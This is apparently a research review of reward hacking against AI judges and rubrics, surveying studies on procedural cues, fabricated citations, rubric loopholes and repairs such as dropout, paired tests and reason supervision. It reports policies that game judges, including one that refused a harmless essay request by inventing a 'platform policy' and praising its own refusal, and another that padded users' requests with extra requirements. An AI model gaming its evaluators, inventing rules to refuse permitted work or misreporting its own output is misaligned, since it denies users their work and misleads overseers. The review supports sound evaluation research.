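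Policies started exploiting a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in successful answers. On the health questions, blessings were about equally common in successful and unsuccessful answers, and the policy was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and the policy began exploiting it only at step 460. Six runs are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that cues that accompany good work may be among the first a policy learns to overuse.

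Training can also reward a cue only if the policy already produces it occasionally. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often a policy initially wrote a pattern by how often the judge accepted it, and could use the result to predict which of the judge's flaws the policy would exploit first. The run that collapsed into bare "Thought Process:" openers fits this account.

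Citations are another likely candidate, because models can easily invent them and few evaluators check them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) found that the rate of fabricated citations in open-weight models rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after post-training, the stage at which developers train a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. A simple scorer based only on surface features of citations, not on whether the sources existed, rated the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

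Rewarding citations without checking them would produce these results, but so would ordinary instruction-following, which also leads a model to supply sources when asked. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but it didn't. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", because proving that the reward is the cause would require changing it during training.

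### An invented usage policy

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder for the models trained against them to exploit. The requests had no answer key, so the researchers chose OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and treated its scores as the truth. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and they used the results to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning traces and scores, and were then trained with reinforcement learning to match the scores.

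The researchers used these small judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Throughout training, both the small judge and the gold-standard judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new requests.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually exploited that judge. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from that judge, while their gold-standard scores rose for a while and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Giving the judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b didn't prevent it, and neither did penalising the policy for moving too far from the original model.

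With the reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising too, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Testing the judges on a fixed set of answers would not have predicted this difference. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly more (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88) than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.86).

When the researchers read the outputs behind the sudden rise, they found that Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, had stopped doing what users asked. One user wanted at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The model refused, citing "platform policy", and wrote a line announcing the end of its response. Below that line, it claimed to have "correctly refused the task" and added a usage policy, made up to fit the request, that forbids essays,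 personal development plans and advice on habits. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 outputs they inspected.

This is an unusually clear case of a judge giving credit for a cited standard. The output contains none of the requested work, whereas in most experiments with procedural cues, the cue accompanies a real answer that may earn some of the credit. Refusing a harmless request deserves a high score only if some rule forbids the request, and the only evidence for that rule is text the model wrote. But the output also contains a false ending and a favourable review of itself, either of which could influence a judge. Liu and colleagues didn't test these parts separately, so the invented usage policy may account for only some of the score.

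The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark Feuer and colleagues used, GPT-4.1 chose the Llama policy's creative writing over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. That placed the policy above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o4-mini (79.8%). But the policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It added requirements to the user's request that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own. An answer that did only what the user asked could then lose marks for not meeting the added requirements.

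Liu and colleagues tried to protect the gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, by adding rules against this exact pattern to its instructions, which already included rules against manipulative outputs. The judge still failed to detect it. However, training with a reasoning judge doesn't always lead to this strategy. The two Qwen policies didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard-V2.

Training with reasoning judges produced answers that deceived the gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, while training with the other judges did not. But when reasoning judges had learned only from gpt-oss-120b's scores, without seeing its reasoning traces, policies trained with them earned high scores from those judges and not from gpt-oss-120b. A likely explanation is that a small judge that imitates a larger one's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits the small judge exploits both.

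### Judging errors and gaps in the rubric

Developers often use rubrics to train models on questions without a single right answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for example, a language model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 rubric items for each medical or science question. Each item is essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. An AI judge uses the items to score the answers of the model being trained, and the score becomes the reward.

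In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two problems with this method. The judge may credit an item that the answer doesn't satisfy, or it may apply every item correctly while the rubric leaves out something important. To study both, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics but took no part in training.

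To measure judging errors, the researchers took the items that the training judge had credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated what share, weighted by importance, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Late in training, then, most of the apparent progress came from misleading the judge. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

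The two judges made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the errors, the judge credited an answer that met only part of an item. In 35%, it treated something as stated when the answer only implied it or left out its supporting detail. In 29%, it accepted a related point in place of the required one.

A judge may credit a rubric item when the required content is missing. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asked how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge credited it with asking.

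To test how much such credit depends on content, Fan and Yoon had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers to remove everything an item required and keep the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for the item in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the edits removed generic statements instead, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. Removing the required content therefore lowered the share by only 11 and 25 percentage points more than removing generic statements did.

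One such error can reverse the direction of training. Suppose a judge scores four answers 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.3 of the first score is for something that the answer omits. The first answer is above the group's average of 0.575, so GRPO makes similar answers more likely. With its proper score of 0.4, it would be below the new average of 0.5, and GRPO would make similar answers less likely.

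### What the rubric leaves out

To look for gaps in the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b on medical questions. Using the rubrics, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The panel's ratings on seven-point scales changed as follows.

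| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Rubric items that rewarded answers for including particular facts, disclaimers or formatting carried 90.2% of the total weight. Only 8.6% went to items that penalised faults or required the judge to check whether a claim was true. During training, the share of inclusion items that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault and truth-checking items it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

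This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should mention but not every way an answer might mislead. It also favours signs that a procedure was followed. For example, a standard disclaimer can satisfy an item requiring a safety warning, whether or not the advice above it is safe.

Training with gpt-oss-120b, a more accurate judge than GPT-4o-mini, reduced the harm but did not remove it. In a comparison of all four runs, overall quality on medical questions fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 points after training with gpt-oss-120b. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

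The evidence that the rubrics' imbalance caused the remaining decline is only correlational, since the researchers didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics. The ratings without rubrics also come from AI judges, which often favour longer answers, so their preference for the shorter originals is the opposite of their usual bias. Asking them to rate conciseness may have made them stricter about length, but that wouldn't easily explain the lower ratings for factual correctness.

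### The gap between two judges' scores

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, track reward hacking by having two judges grade the same answers:

gap = training judge's score − stronger judge's score

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the Qwen3 models' answers to benchmark questions from outside the training data. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers used it only for these checks.

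For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit.

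A widening gap between the two judges' scores during training suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge. A large gap alone doesn't prove reward hacking, because one judge may be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness would leave the gap the same size throughout training.

The researchers' remedy, Rubric Dropout, randomly drops 30% or 50% of each rubric's items at every training step. The same items count for all answers to a prompt, so comparisons among those answers remain fair. A stock phrase that satisfies one item adds to the reward only when that item counts.

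On average, this favours the same answers as the full rubric. What changes is how much an answer's lead over its group varies from step to step. If an answer leads by dₖ points on item *k* and the method drops each item with probability *f*, then

average lead = (1 − f) × Σ dₖ

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × Σ dₖ²

Two answers might each lead by six points, one through a single six-point item and the other through six one-point items. If a random half of the items is dropped, both lead by three points on average, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first answer's lead and about 1.2 for the second's. Training therefore receives a steadier signal for broad improvements than for tricks that satisfy a single item. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

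The table shows the average gap between steps 400 and 600, in percentage points.

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| 8B, science | 37.2 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| 4B, medical | 46.9 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| 4B, science | 46.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 50.0 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| 1.7B, science | 48.1 | 45.2 | 43.9 |

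For the largest model, dropping half the items closed about a fifth of the gap in science and a twentieth in medicine. For the smallest model, the medical gap grew slightly. Most of the gap remained in every case.

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. Claude gave the largest model's late science answers an average of 57.4% with half the items dropped, compared with 50.4% without dropout. But the run without dropout had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it there would have worked better than continuing with dropout. A developer can find that peak only by checking the policy with something other than the training judge, because the training judge's scores keep rising.

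Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that uses fewer resources and needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it generate answers, and measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four of their runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

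Some rubrics state the same requirement twice, which weakens dropout. If each copy drops out half the time, both disappear only a quarter of the time, and the rest of the time a trick aimed at that requirement still earns credit. Block Dropout, which drops similar items together, raised Claude's scores further in both subjects at every model size. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the items that best separate a group's answers, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. On medical questions, it lowered Claude's average late score from 28.2% to 27.0%.

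### Repairing the rubric

Dropout leaves the wording of the rubric unchanged, including any loopholes. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests for loopholes with impossible tasks, each with evidence and a record of which claims are permitted. On 45 difficult cases, even the best model-written rubrics rewarded answers that exploited a loophole 36% of the time, while rubrics that followed the record never did. These rates depend heavily on how the researchers verify the answers. Changing only the verification set-up, while keeping one model's rubrics, answers and scores fixed, moved the rate between 33.3% and 75.6%.

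In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search rubrics for loopholes before training begins. In their method, RubricArmor, one model writes an answer that satisfies every rubric item but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the valid items. This cycle runs up to seven times. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia would get full marks until a revision added the missing check.

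Using the repaired rubrics, the researchers chose the better of two answers 77.1% of the time. The best competing method reached 74.0%, and rubrics written in one attempt reached 70.1%. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers.

The researchers then trained three policies on the repaired rubrics and compared them with policies trained on other rubrics. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style. This is indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because padding and heavy formatting are common ways to exploit a rubric. But the researchers didn't measure the gap between a training judge and a stronger one, so their results can't show how much the repairs would narrow it. The judge in these final comparisons was GPT-4.1, which Liu and colleagues' policies had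 deceived.

Fan and Yoon instead repair the rubric during training. Their method, MetaRubric, gives each item three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score is used. Between stages of training, the method also rewrites vague items. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, accuracy was 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher after training with MetaRubric than after training with a fixed judge. Part of this gain may come from an additional reward, which checks whether another model can answer factual questions from the policy's response alone.

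### When a stronger judge shares the error

The gap between two judges' scores reveals only errors that the stronger judge doesn't make. In the experiment with the invented usage policy, the gold-standard judge's scores rose along with the training judge's, so a developer watching for a widening gap could have missed the failure. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human experts about as well as human graders agree with one another, but the researchers don't rule out errors that the panel shares with the training judges.

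Arithmetic problems let researchers measure such shared errors because an answer key shows which answers are wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school problems, judge its own answers without the key, and train on its verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Zhou then showed the incorrect answers to judges that were not used in training.

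| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

All the judges, including the larger Qwen model and those from other developers, accepted more wrong answers after the policy was trained. Even requiring three judges to agree let through more than half of the wrong answers. These are small models, and Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by preventing it from reasoning step by step. When it could reason, it got most problems right, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

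Zhou also repeated the training with rewards based on the answer key, keeping the algorithm and the data the same. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy barely changed.

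## How to test and repair a judge

Zhou could compare a judge's acceptance rate with the truth because arithmetic problems have an answer key. Developers can run a similar test on other kinds of work if they first collect answers that experts have sorted into valid and invalid.

### A paired test

Take a set of tasks with one valid and one invalid answer to each. Write every answer in two versions that differ only in a procedural cue, such as a citation or the sentence "I verified this against the source". Then have the judge accept or reject each of the four versions on its own, in random order. Two quantities summarise the results:

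cue effect = share accepted with the cue − share accepted without it

separation = share of valid answers accepted − share of invalid answers accepted

In the test, the cue appears equally often on valid and invalid answers, so it doesn't indicate whether an answer is valid. A perfect judge would have a cue effect of 0 and a separation of 100 percentage points. Statisticians call the separation Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends reporting (J + 1) / 2 instead, with J as a fraction. This is the average of the share of valid answers a judge accepts and the share of invalid answers it rejects.

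Moon and colleagues' results for the comment "correct code" show why both the cue effect and the separation are necessary. On Python programs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had large cue effects (18.6 points on right programs and 15.4 on wrong ones), but its separation rose slightly, from 44.9 points to 48.1. GPT-4o had smaller cue effects (7.5 and 12.1 points), but its separation fell from 47.8 points to 43.2.

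Grading the cue-free versions twice shows how many verdicts change by chance. The invalid answers should include models' own mistakes as well as planted errors, since marking schemes had opposite effects on the two. With 200 valid and 200 invalid answers, the margin of error on the separation is about 8 points for a judge that accepts 90% of the valid ones and 60% of the invalid ones. Anyone who plans to repair the judge should save some types of cue for the final test.

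### Why a lower false positive rate is not enough

Suppose the developer adds a warning about unsupported claims to that judge's prompt. The table shows two possible results when the judge then evaluates 100 valid and 100 invalid answers.

| | Valid answers accepted | Invalid answers accepted | Separation | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 90 | 60 | 30 points | 70 |
| Stricter with everything | 60 | 30 | 30 points | 70 |
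| Stricter with invalid work | 88 | 20 | 68 points | 32 |

In the second row, the false positive rate halves, but the judge makes as many mistakes as before because it now rejects 30 more valid answers. Only the third row shows selective discernment, because trust in invalid work falls by 40 points and trust in valid work by only 2.

The change in the second row may still be useful. An accepted answer is now valid 67% of the time instead of 60%, which could matter to someone using the judge as a reward model. But a rejection is less informative, because only 64% of rejected answers are invalid, down from 80%. If the judge gives scores, its developer can make a similar trade by raising the pass mark. To test whether a repair did more than that, the developer can set the pass marks so that the judge accepts the same share of valid answers before and after the repair, then compare how many invalid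 answers it accepts.

### What agreement and consistency leave out

Developers often validate a judge by how well it agrees with people or with itself. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured agreement for 21 judges and consistency for 16 of them, using about 541,000 verdicts in all. On MT-Bench, where people compare pairs of chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the answer that people preferred 84.9% of the time. But its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.51:

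κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Every judge had such a gap, which Norman and colleagues attribute to chance agreement. They estimate chance agreement at about one-third. At that rate, 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78, so chance explains only part of the gap. The rest probably comes from ties, because the 84.9% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

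A judge can be consistent without being accurate. One that always chose the first answer, or always chose the answer with a citation, would be perfectly consistent. Qwen3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when it repeated its comparisons, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Yet it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, even though every answer appeared in both. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, its chance-corrected agreement with those labels (kappa) was 0.29.

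A judge can also agree with people by relying on superficial features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation and formatting in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. The predictors matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. On RewardBench, another common test for judges, always preferring the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time.

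Agreement among AI judges is no more reliable a guide to how well they judge. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges and three people graded legal reasoning about European human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the AI judges agreed with each other more than the people did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09), but each AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The people agreed so little that their average is a noisy standard, so even a good judge might correlate weakly with it.

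Norman and colleagues propose a minimum set of checks: report kappa, swap the order of the answers, repeat each comparison at least three times, use benchmarks for both preference and correctness, and look for position bias whenever consistency is above 0.95. These checks would have exposed Qwen3 8B's bias toward one position. None of them adds a procedural cue, so the paired test is still necessary.

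### Judges that overlook changes in substance

A repair can eliminate the cue effect by making a judge less responsive to everything, so Chen and colleagues measure two rates. Invariance is how often a verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter, such as a change of format. Sensitivity is how often it changes after an edit that should matter. A judge that gives every answer the same verdict has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity, so averaging the two rates would give it a score of 50% even though it ignores the text.

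Researchers tested whether seven judges could tell when a claim goes further than its evidence. To do this, they edited claims to make them stronger. Some edits widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it sound more certain by removing a hedge or adding words such as "substantially and consistently". Three people checked each edit, and the researchers kept only the edits that a majority agreed had made the claim stronger.

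The researchers set a pass mark for each judge's scores so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after the harmless edits. On average, 94.5% did. But the judges changed their verdict after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it, ranging from 9% for Llama 4 Scout to 56% for Claude Haiku 4.5. They changed it 45% of the time for a stronger quantifier ("all" instead of "some") and only 21% of the time for a missing hedge. These rates may understate what the judges detected, since a score might change without crossing the pass mark, but they do describe the verdicts a developer would receive.

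### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest repair is to tell the judge to ignore a particular cue. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tried five prompts that ranged from no warning to very strict instructions about citations. With no warning, GPT-5.5 chose an answer with citation-style labels over an identical answer without them 85.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 50.9% of the time.

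According to the paper's summary, warnings cut the win rate of worse answers with citations from as much as 50.5% to zero. The 50.5% comes from pairs whose answers differed only slightly. Both human annotators preferred the supposedly better answer in only 1 of 100 such pairs, so most of those wins were over an answer of about the same quality.

In a harder set of 100 pairs, both answers were correct, but the one that cited sources omitted or weakened a necessary step. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. Under stricter prompts, the judges often called these pairs ties, so the warning suppressed their preference for citations but also made them less able to recognise the better answer. They still chose the right answer at least 93% of the time when the other was wrong, so a developer who tested only on such pairs would have missed this problem.

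Zhao and colleagues restored the judge's accuracy by splitting the task into two calls. In the first, a model removes the citations and records each answer's conclusion, how complete its support is, and any unsupported claims. In the second, the judge compares the two records. With this method, the judge chose the complete answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases. But the record has an entry for exactly the kind of flaw the researchers had planted, so the method may do less well on flaws nobody anticipated. It would also work poorly for legal examinations, where the citation is part of the answer.

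### Asking the judge to review its verdict

In self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict, analyses whether a bias influenced it, and then decides again. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a warning and with an outside critic on seven kinds of bias. Self-debiasing improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, by up to 15 points. A warning worked better against fabricated citations, and the table shows how often each judge chose the right answer for that bias.

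| Judge | No repair | Warning | Self-debiasing | Outside critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

Without a repair, Claude made 106 mistakes on these questions. The warning corrected 62 of them and self-debiasing corrected 28. In its review, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false but, as with the impossible statistics, didn't act on the problem. It still concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

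These percentages don't measure whether a judge can tell a right answer with a citation from a wrong one, because the fabricated citation was always on the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100%. Yin and colleagues report that self-debiasing didn't turn right verdicts into wrong ones, but no right answer in the set had a citation for the judge to distrust. The paired test would expose a judge that rejects every cited answer, because half of the valid answers in that test carry the cue.

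The review also works better when the prompt names the bias. Self-debiasing improved Claude's accuracy on fabricated citations by 5.6 points when the prompt named the bias, and by 2.0 when it asked about "any systematic bias". On wordy wrong answers, the gains were 4.6 and 0.8 points. The researchers consider the general prompt nearly as effective, which holds for position and emotional tone but not for citations and length. Developers who don't know which bias to name can therefore expect smaller gains on those two.

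The outside critic is a model trained to detect bias in a judge's verdict and explain it to the judge, which can then reconsider. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained it on length, position, majority opinion and emotional tone. For those four, it raised accuracy by an average of 18.5% across eight judges. Yin and colleagues tested it on three cues that were not in its training. It helped all three judges with fabricated citations, but for confident wording and professional formatting, it lowered accuracy in five of the six combinations of judge and cue.

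### Longer reasoning

A judge can also reason at length before its first verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. On RewardBench, reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times the computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised it by only 4.5 points and took eight times the computation. Reasoning also made verdicts more stable. When the prompt included a false majority opinion, 91.8% of verdicts stayed the same with reasoning, compared with 86.6% without it. On safety questions, however, a detailed rubric worked better than reasoning.

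Wang and colleagues' earlier study, *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, seems to contradict this. When DeepSeek-R1 was told that most people favoured the worse response, its accuracy on one preference dataset fell from 73% to 37%. The researchers conclude that reasoning gives little protection against pressure to conform.

The task explains part of the disagreement. The same kind of false majority lowered the average accuracy of five models by at most 4 points on factual questions, but by 17 to 38 points on the preference datasets. A judge can check a factual answer by working it out, but it has no comparable way to determine which of two acceptable responses people prefer.

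The apparent benefit of reasoning also depends on which models are compared. R1 lost an average of about 21 points on the four preference datasets, while DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning, lost 33. But GPT-4o, also not a reasoning model, lost only 7. So reasoning may help within one family of models without making every reasoning model more robust than every other model. Jayarao and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they changed only the reasoning mode, but they didn't test citations or claims of authority.

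A third study, *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 types of cue, including citations, and measured how often adding a cue turned a judge's correct verdict into a wrong one. The overall rate was 11.8% for R1 and 12.4% for Kimi K2 Instruct, which doesn't use long reasoning. With citations, R1 did worse than Kimi, at 10.6% to 5.8%. Reasoning therefore seems most useful when the judge can use it to check the answer, and it doesn't reliably protect against an appeal to authority.

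### Training on counterexamples

A repair that takes more resources is to retrain the judge on examples in which the cue favors the worse answer. Researchers have retrained a reward model this way for one kind of cue, empty openings. Zhou and colleagues extended the approach to all 12 types of cue in their benchmark. For cues such as citations, confident wording and attractive formatting, they had GPT-4o write plausible wrong answers that prominently displayed the cue. They then rewarded the judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for choosing the better answer.

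Training with counterexamples reduced the share of correct verdicts that a cue overturned from 26.9% to 10.8%, while the same training without them reduced it only to 20.7%. The counterexamples slightly weakened general judgement, lowering the JudgeBench score from 53.4% to 49.7%. Increasing the share of counterexamples worsened results on most of the general benchmarks and made the judge only slightly more robust.

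One result suggests that the judge overcorrected. Before training, its accuracy was 71.8% without the cues and 61.4% with them. Afterwards, it was 72.1% without them and 77.4% with them. A judge that had learned to ignore the cues would have scored about the same with or without them. This judge seems to have learned to count them against an answer, which raises its score on a benchmark where citations and confident wording always accompany the worse answer. In ordinary use, it could penalise good work for citing sources.

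### Supervising the judge's reasons

The repairs so far address the verdict, but a judge can reach the right verdict because of a cue. In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for an app called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the better response. o3 checked the lengths and noticed that the other response never named the app. o3-mini gave credit for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters" without counting the characters.

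The researchers' measure, Rationale Consistency, is the share of a human expert's specific reasons that the judge also gives. One broad reason from the judge can't count as a match for several human ones. In the example, the expert gave four reasons; o3 gave three of them and o3-mini gave none. The best of 19 models averaged only about 40%. The measure can underrate a judge, because a judge gets no credit for a sound reason that the expert didn't list.

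To train judges, the researchers multiplied two scores:

reward = score for reasons × score for verdict

The verdict score is 1 if the judge chooses the same response as the expert and 0 otherwise. The score for reasons is higher when reasons that match the expert's come early in the judge's list. If the expert gave three reasons and the judge's first and third match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 3, or about 0.56. If the judge's third and fourth match instead, it is (1/3 + 2/4) / 3, or about 0.28. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge's verdicts stopped following from them.

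Rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse. The judge's consistency with human reasons fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, consistency rose to 37.2% and one-sided praise almost disappeared. In creative writing, which had a separate set of annotators, the combined reward raised consistency only from 23.9% to 25.3%, while rewarding only the verdict lowered it to 16.8%.

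The combined reward also improved verdicts. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained with it scored 79.1% on JudgeBench and 86.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 70.0% and 83.6% when trained on verdicts alone. RM-Bench presents its answers in several styles, so the gain there is some evidence of resistance to superficial features, but neither benchmark isolates the effect of procedural cues. Judges also often leave out cues that influenced them, so the written reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

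The researchers then used a larger, 30-billion-parameter judge as a reward model. The policy trained with it scored 69.1% on creative writing in Arena-Hard-V2, versus 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. Liu and colleagues' policies had earned high scores on the same benchmark by deceiving its AI judge, so the higher score doesn't prove that the writing was better.

### Choosing a repair

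These repairs differ in cost and in how far researchers have tested them. A test on a fixed benchmark can't show whether a policy would find new ways to exploit the repaired judge.

| Repair | Main cost | Test on unfamiliar cues | Test in training a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | A few sentences | No, the warning named the cue | No |
| Removing citations before judging | A second call | No | No |
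| Self-debiasing | Two further steps | Partly, with a general question about bias | No |
| Outside critic | Training a detector and running it on each verdict | Yes, with mixed results | No |
| Longer reasoning | More computation per verdict | Yes, since it targets no particular cue | Yes, and some policies still deceived the judge |
| Training on counterexamples | New examples and access to the model's weights | No, the same 12 types appeared in training and testing | No |
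| Supervising reasons | Human-written reasons and retraining | No separate test | Yes, with higher benchmark scores |

A developer who knows which cue misleads the judge can start with a warning, because it is easy to add and worked best against fabricated citations. The paired test will show whether the judge now also marks down valid answers that cite their sources. For a reward model, the evidence favours supervising the judge's reasons over a warning alone, but collecting those reasons takes expert time. The developer should then repeat the paired test on the policy's newest answers during training, because a cue that was rare in the original test set may have become common.

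## How to oversee process without rewarding empty procedure

Experts can test a judge only on work whose validity somebody already knows. Nobody knows whether a forecast about the next thirty years is valid, and training on the outcome would mean waiting thirty years for the first reward. In their 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued that developers should therefore supervise how AI systems reason. The essay explains the approach of Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit.

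They also worry about reward hacking, for example by a capable system that tampers with a sensor or corrupts an institution. They propose instead dividing a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, and having people demonstrate and judge those. In much the same way, engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but trusted the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold because they understood its parts and the plan.

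To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, for instance, a system would define the benefit, search for papers, and ask whether each one studied similar people, used a randomised trial and had an acceptable risk of bias. It would then summarise the papers that pass. An overseer, meaning the person or model that approves the work, can check each step. But a model could write "randomised trial, low risk of bias" beside every paper without reading any of them, and an overseer who reads only the finished table couldn't distinguish this from a careful review. Dividing the work into steps helps only if the overseer opens some of the papers.

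### Approving a step before anyone knows the result

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address plans that earn a high reward over several steps in ways a human overseer may not notice. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that come later, so a policy can learn an early step whose only merit is that it makes a later reward easier to get. MONA replaces those later rewards with the overseer's own estimate of how useful the step will be:

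ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer gives this approval without seeing what the step led to.

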